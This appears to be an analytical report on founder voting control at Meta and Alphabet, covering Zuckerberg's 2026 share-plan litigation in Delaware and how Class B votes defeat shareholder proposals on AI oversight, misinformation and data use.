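Facebook tried something similar in April 2016, when it proposed issuing two non-voting shares for each existing share so that Zuckerberg could give away most of his wealth and keep control. By the formula above, he could have sold two thirds of his stake without losing any votes. Shareholders approved the plan that June, with his votes deciding the result, and investors sued in Delaware. Facebook dropped the plan in September 2017, days before a trial at which Zuckerberg was due to testify. He said that the rise in Facebook's share price would let him fund his philanthropy and keep voting control for at least 20 years. Nine years later, he still had 60.6% of the votes.

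The 2026 plan gives Zuckerberg much less freedom to sell shares, but this time public shareholders did not get to vote on it. Two pension and benefit funds of a steamfitters' union local and two individual investors sued in the Delaware Court of Chancery on 27 October. They accuse Zuckerberg of breaching his duties as controlling shareholder and the other directors of approving unfair terms. Dina reports their claim that he "bullied" the committee by threatening to leave California and to block any new issue of voting shares. They also dispute the committee's independence. Xu disclosed that he is a friend of Zuckerberg's, and according to the complaint he gave at least $2 million to a campaign against the tax.

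The plaintiffs argue that Zuckerberg's threat to leave California was empty because Proposition 40 applied to anyone who lived there on 1 January 2026. They are right that leaving would not have spared him that tax, but it could have protected him from a later one. The committee also had its own reason to want him near Meta's AI staff.

Voters then rejected Proposition 40. Its union sponsor plans to try again in 2028, according to CalMatters' *California voters reject Prop 40 billionaire tax* (2026). Under the committee's August offer, this result would have meant no dividend, but the final terms let Zuckerberg sell the same amount of stock whether or not he owes the tax.

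Meta wanted a full trial before 19 January 2027, when the plan was due to take effect. The court refused and scheduled a hearing for early January on whether to block the plan temporarily, according to Law360's *Meta Share Plan Fight Gets January Injunction Hearing*. Meta has since agreed not to issue the shares while the litigation continues. Scott (2026) reported on 19 November, in *April Delaware Trial Will Decide Whether Meta Can Shield Zuckerberg's Voting Power*, that ten lawsuits have been combined into one case, with a trial due in April. Meta says it will defend itself vigorously and points out that the full board approved the plan unanimously on the recommendation of independent directors.

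CLS Blue Sky Blog describes Delaware judges alternating between deferring to founder-CEOs' business decisions and applying a much stricter test of whether a deal was entirely fair. In a dispute similar to Meta's, the Court of Chancery blocked a stock restructuring meant to preserve the founders' control of the internet company Cloudflare. Law360's *Catching Up With Delaware's Chancery Court* reports that the judge has allowed Cloudflare to seek immediate review, so a higher court could rule on that plan before Meta's case goes to trial.

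## Why AI proposals fail, with and without the founders' votes

Between 2023 and 2026, no AI proposal at Alphabet or Meta got more than 19% of the vote. The founders' opposition was enough to defeat every one of them. But most would have lost anyway, because most of the other shareholders who voted were against them too.

### Two ways to count Alphabet's 2026 vote

The proposal for one vote per share got 3,847 million of 12,370 million votes at Alphabet in 2026, or 31.1%, according to *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis of the company's filings. (The total includes about 20 million abstentions.) All the Class B shares together carry 8,358 million votes. If every Class B holder voted against the proposal, then

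outside support = 3,847 / (12,370 − 8,358) = 95.9%.

Page and Brin hold only about 7,474 million of those votes. Removing theirs alone gives

outside support = 3,847 / (12,370 − 7,474) = 78.6%.

Both estimates assume that the founders voted all their shares against the proposal. The higher one also assumes that all the remaining Class B holders, with about 884 million votes, voted against it. The lower one counts those holders as outsiders, however they voted.

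At Meta the choice hardly matters, because Zuckerberg owns nearly all of Class B. In *Meta AGM Results*, the governance newsletter corpgov removed his votes from the 2026 count and found that 85.2% of the outside votes supported one vote per share. The earlier rough figure of 68% was lower because it assumed that every outside share voted, and many did not. If Alphabet's ordinary shareholders think much like Meta's, their support was probably closer to 85% than to 96%. At 96%, only about 145 million of some 4 billion Class A votes would have gone against the proposal.

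Neither Alphabet estimate covers people who did not vote. Holders of about 1,231 million votes took no part in the meeting, and brokers held another 580 million without instructions from the owners.

The definition of an insider can also reverse a result. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* concludes that most outside votes opposed the company's executive pay, because approval falls from 80.75% to 40.7% when all Class B votes are excluded. If only the founders' votes are excluded, approval is about 51%.

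Shareholders have asked Meta three years in a row to publish its voting results by share class, which would remove the need to estimate how each class voted. Under the 2026 request, reproduced in PRI's *Disclose Votes by Share Class at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*, disclosure would have started with the 2027 meeting. Its sponsors pointed out that some companies already publish such figures and that the Council of Institutional Investors recommends doing so. PRI's *Disclosure of voting results based on class of shares at Meta*, which contains an earlier version, argued that disclosure would let shareholders see how responsive Meta was to concerns that most of them shared.

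The request got 20.1% of the vote in 2026. Glass Lewis described its outside support as near a majority, but based on Meta's vote count, it was about 65%. The same disclosure would be more useful at Alphabet, where estimates for a single vote can differ by 17 points.

### The break-even point

When insiders oppose a proposal, its reported support cannot exceed the outsiders' portion of the votes. Outsiders are evenly split when reported support is half that portion. If *i* is the insiders' fraction of the votes cast, then

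break-even support = (1 − *i*) / 2.

At Alphabet in 2026, Class B was 67.6% of the votes cast, so the break-even point was 16.2%. Counting only the founders as insiders raises it to 19.8%. At Meta, Class B had 3,423 million of the 4,960 million votes for or against equal voting, according to the *Form 8-K* (2026) in which the company reported the voting results to the SEC. That makes Class B's share 69.0% and the break-even point 15.5%.

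No AI proposal reached the break-even point at either company in 2026. The proposal for a report on the data Alphabet uses to build AI came closest, with 12.3% reported support. Even if all Class B votes are excluded, its support was about 38%.

The table below gives reported support in percent, followed by outside support in brackets. For Alphabet, the lower outside figure excludes the founders' votes and the higher one excludes all Class B votes. For Meta, the outside figure excludes all Class B votes. The percentages exclude abstentions.

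| Proposal | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Alphabet** | | | | |
| One vote per share | 30.8 (74–91) | 31.3 (77–95) | 30.7 (76–95) | 31.1 (79–96) |
| Algorithm disclosures (Trillium) | 17.0 (41–50) | | | |
| Human rights and targeted ads | 18.0 (44–54) | 18.6 (46–56) | 14.3 (36–44) | |
| AI misinformation | | 17.6 (43–54) | | 9.3 (24–29) |
| Board oversight of AI (Trillium in 2024) | | 7.4 (18–22) | | 3.7 (10–12) |
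| AI data use | | | 12.4 (31–39) | 12.3 (31–38) |
| Climate goals (Trillium) | | | 8.2 (20–26) | 7.4 (19–23) |
| **Meta** | | | | |
| One vote per share | | 26.3 (84) | 25.8 (82) | 26.5 (85) |
| AI misinformation | | 16.7 (54) | | |
| Human rights and AI-targeted ads | | 14.5 (46) | | |
| AI data use | | | 9.9 (32) | 10.2 (33) |
| Deepfakes and child exploitation | | | 6.5 (21) | |
| AI chatbots and data protection | | | | 6.6 (21) |
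| Climate commitments | | | | 6.9 (22) |
| Results by share class | | 17.1 (55) | 20.6 (66) | 20.1 (65) |

The earlier counts for Alphabet come from its *2023 Annual Meeting of Stockholders* and its *Form 8-K* filings (2024 and 2025). The earlier counts for Meta come from its *Form 8-K* filings (2024 and 2025).

The figures for outside support at Alphabet are less certain for 2023 to 2025 than for 2026. They use the founders' 2026 votes and the 847 million Class B shares that Alphabet's *Form 10-Q* (2025) lists for July 2025. The number of Class B shares falls as holders convert them, so insiders probably had more votes in the earlier years, and outside support was probably a little higher than the table shows.

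### The AI proposals that may have won outsiders over

An AI proposal won its clearest majority among outside shareholders at Meta in May 2024. The proposal, from the investment firm Arjuna Capital, the campaign group Ekō and Open MIC, asked for an annual report on the risks of misinformation produced or spread with generative AI. ISS recommended voting for it.

Removing the 3,448 million Class B votes leaves 839 million votes for and 727 million against, or 53.6% outside support. (Meta's filing lists 3,448 million as the number of Class B shares, but that must be the number of votes, since the company had about 343 million such shares a year later.) Open MIC's *Majority of Independent Shareholders Support More Disclosure, Accountability at META* gives the same percentage. A later Open MIC release, *2024 Shareholder Votes Send Strong Message to Meta and Alphabet* (2024), raised the estimate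 to 56.3%, which requires removing about 76 million more votes than Class B carries.

Whether the similar proposal at Alphabet that June won a majority of outside shareholders' votes depends on who counts as an outsider. Its reported support was 17.6%. A majority of outside votes required about 16.4% if all Class B votes are excluded, and about 20.4% if only Page's and Brin's are. The proposal therefore had a majority under the first definition but probably not under the second. Open MIC estimated its outside support at 45.7%, which is also short of a majority.

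The same uncertainty applies to the targeted-ads proposals at Alphabet in 2023 and 2024. Trillium's 2023 request for algorithm disclosures did almost as well, with between 41% and 50% outside support, far more than any of Trillium's later proposals in the table.

### Why outsiders vote against AI proposals

The founders have the same number of votes on every item at a meeting. If they oppose all the shareholder proposals, any differences in the results come from other shareholders. At Alphabet's 2024 meeting, at least three quarters of the outside votes supported equal voting rights and roughly half supported the report on AI misinformation, but only about a fifth supported Trillium's proposal to make a board committee responsible for AI. Outside shareholders were evidently willing to vote against the board, but most still rejected Trillium's proposal.

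Glass Lewis suggests that investors are reluctant to override a board unless the sponsor has identified a clear problem and a sensible solution. Shareholders may also worry that audit committees already have too much to do. Both concerns would help explain why a 2026 proposal to put AI in the charter of Alphabet's audit committee got only 3.7% of the vote. Alphabet's directors had argued that the whole board was responsible for overseeing AI risks and had the technical knowledge to do so. The proposal on AI data use, which asked for information without changing the board's structure, got more than three times as much support.

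The National Legal and Policy Center sponsored that proposal, whose text appears in PRI's *Report on AI data usage oversight at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*. It asked Alphabet to assess the risks of using outside data unethically or improperly in its AI, citing disputes that included an Irish inquiry into one of Alphabet's AI models and a lawsuit over tracking people in private browsing mode. The center also put an AI data proposal to Meta's shareholders, and Glass Lewis found that the Meta proposal had the most outside support of any AI proposal in 2026.

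Average support for AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta fell from 21.4% in 2024 to 9.8% in 2025 and 7.6% in 2026, according to Glass Lewis. The founders' share of the votes changed too little to explain the drop. Part of it came from a change in the mix of proposals. A request about discrimination in generative AI got 0.5% at Alphabet in 2025, and one about water use and AI got 1.5% in 2026. Support for the AI data proposal hardly changed at either company.

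But outside investors also became less willing to support some requests they had backed before. When Vancity Investment Management brought a misinformation proposal to Alphabet in 2026, it got 9.3%, about half the 2024 result. Even on the more generous count, outside support fell from 54% to 29%. The wording and the sponsor had changed, so the drop does not prove that investors had stopped worrying about misinformation.

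### Amazon, Apple and Microsoft

Amazon has no shares with ten votes each, so its results suggest how these proposals might do without founder control. In 2026 its shareholders voted on a request for a report on how AI and data centers would affect its emissions targets. The request got 18.4% of the vote, while similar ones got 7.4% at Alphabet and 6.9% at Meta. Without the insiders' votes, the Alphabet and Meta figures rise to between 19% and 23%. Those votes therefore account for the whole gap with Amazon, but all three proposals still lose heavily without them.

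A proposal for an AI advisory council focused on workers got even less support from Amazon's shareholders, 0.001% in 2026. But the 2024 average was higher than any AI result at Alphabet or Meta that year, so stronger results at Amazon must have helped raise it.

AI proposals have also failed at companies without founder control. Open MIC reported that in the months before Meta's 2024 vote, a proposal similar to its own got 21% of the vote at Microsoft, and one about AI's risks to workers got 37.5% at Apple. The Conference Board's *Proxy Voting Weekly Digest* (2024) compared Apple's result with the three AI votes at Alphabet, which got 19%, 18% and 7%, and attributed part of the difference to Alphabet's share structure. That explanation is fair for the two higher results, but support for Trillium's proposal, which got 7%, would still be well short of Apple's without the founders' votes.

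Founder control does make a sizeable minority look small. Alphabet's 2026 AI data proposal had at least as much support among outside shareholders as Trillium's 2025 emissions proposal had at BJ's Wholesale Club. BJ's later settled, but Alphabet's official result was 12%, and its directors did not have to worry that a few more investors would change their minds.

### Which proposals can return

The founders' votes also affect what appears on later ballots. Rule 14a-8(i)(12) lets a company exclude a proposal that addresses substantially the same subject as one in its proxy materials during the past five calendar years. The latest vote must have taken place in the past three calendar years and fallen below a threshold:

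- 5% of the votes cast, if shareholders voted on the subject once in those five years
- 15%, if they voted on it twice
- 25%, if they voted on it three or more times

Alphabet could exclude Trillium's climate proposal in 2027. The proposal got 8.2% of the vote in 2025, enough to return after a first vote, but its 7.4% in 2026 was less than half of the 15% it needed after a second. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* gives the resubmission thresholds as 5% after one year and 15% after three, and mistakenly concludes that the proposal can return in 2027.

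The rule counts the founders' votes. Without them, the climate proposal's 19% to 23% would have cleared the threshold. With them, a proposal needs much more outside support to return:

outside support needed = threshold / (1 − *i*).

After a second vote at Alphabet, that comes to 38% if only the founders count as insiders and 46% if all Class B holders do. At a company where every share has one vote and no insider holds a large block, it would be close to 15%.

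Alphabet could also exclude new versions of the 2026 proposals on AI data use, AI misinformation and board oversight of AI from its next three annual meetings if they addressed substantially the same subjects. Each proposal had been voted on twice and received less than 15%. Meta could do the same with the AI data proposal. Meta's AI chatbot proposal received 6.6% in what appears to have been its first vote, so shareholders could submit it again.

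The equal-votes proposal exceeded the 25% threshold at both companies, but by only 1.5 points at Meta, where it needs about 81% of outside votes to stay above it. The request for results by share class got 20.1% at its third vote at Meta, so the company could leave it off the next ballot even though about two thirds of outside votes supported it.

Alphabet and Meta can choose whether to exclude a proposal, and they rarely did so in 2026. If the SEC abolishes Rule 14a-8, these thresholds will no longer apply.

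### Influence without a majority

A losing vote can still help a sponsor in talks with a company. In 2024 the Shareholder Association for Research & Education (SHARE) and a United Church of Canada pension plan asked Meta to let its lead independent director add items to the board's agenda even if Zuckerberg objected. SHARE said outside support was almost 60% and that it would use the result to continue discussions with the board. Based on Meta's vote count, the figure appears to be about 56%.

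Alphabet's new Risk and Compliance Committee looks at first like a bigger success. In 2024, Trillium asked for a board committee to take formal responsibility for AI, and in October 2025 Alphabet created a committee to oversee legal, policy, reputational and operational risks. Alphabet's chair, John Hennessy, told shareholders that the change would help as the board considered "the unique issues posed by emerging technology". *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* credits the 2026 proposal on AI oversight with getting the company to act before the vote.

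That cannot be right, because the 2026 proposal discusses changes Alphabet had already made in October 2025. The committee came from a derivative lawsuit, in which shareholders sue on the company's behalf and any recovery goes to the company. Two public pension funds, from Detroit and Bucks County, sued Alphabet's directors and officers in December 2021, alleging that the defendants, including Page and Brin, had exposed Alphabet to antitrust cases by failing to supervise its business properly. The defendants denied it.

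In a settlement signed in May 2025, Alphabet agreed to create the committee and to spend at least $500 million on compliance over a period of up to ten years, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Notice of Pendency and Proposed Settlement of Derivative Action* (2025). Insurance Journal reported that the new committee would take over risk and compliance from the audit committee. The judge gave final approval on 30 September 2025 (Law360, *In re Alphabet, Inc., Shareholder Derivative Litigation*), and Alphabet set up the committee the next month.

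Trillium's proposal may have had some influence on the directors, but the settlement is enough to explain why the committee was created. The change may even have gone against what the AI campaigners wanted on human rights. The sponsors of the 2026 proposal, whose text appears in PRI's *Formal Oversight of AI Development and Deployment at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*, complained that the October 2025 charters had removed the oversight of civil and human rights that Alphabet added in 2020. The board then cited its existing committees as a reason to vote against the proposal.

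The pension funds got a new committee without winning a shareholder vote. Lawyers quoted in Bloomberg Tax's *Alphabet’s $500 Million Settlement Shows Need for Risk Oversight* (2025) saw the settlement as a reminder that derivative suits can force internal reform. The founders could not use their votes to block the suit, and the settlement binds the company. Bloomberg Law's *Alphabet Investor Suit Ends After $500 Million Deal for Reforms* (2025) reported that the court kept the power to enforce it.
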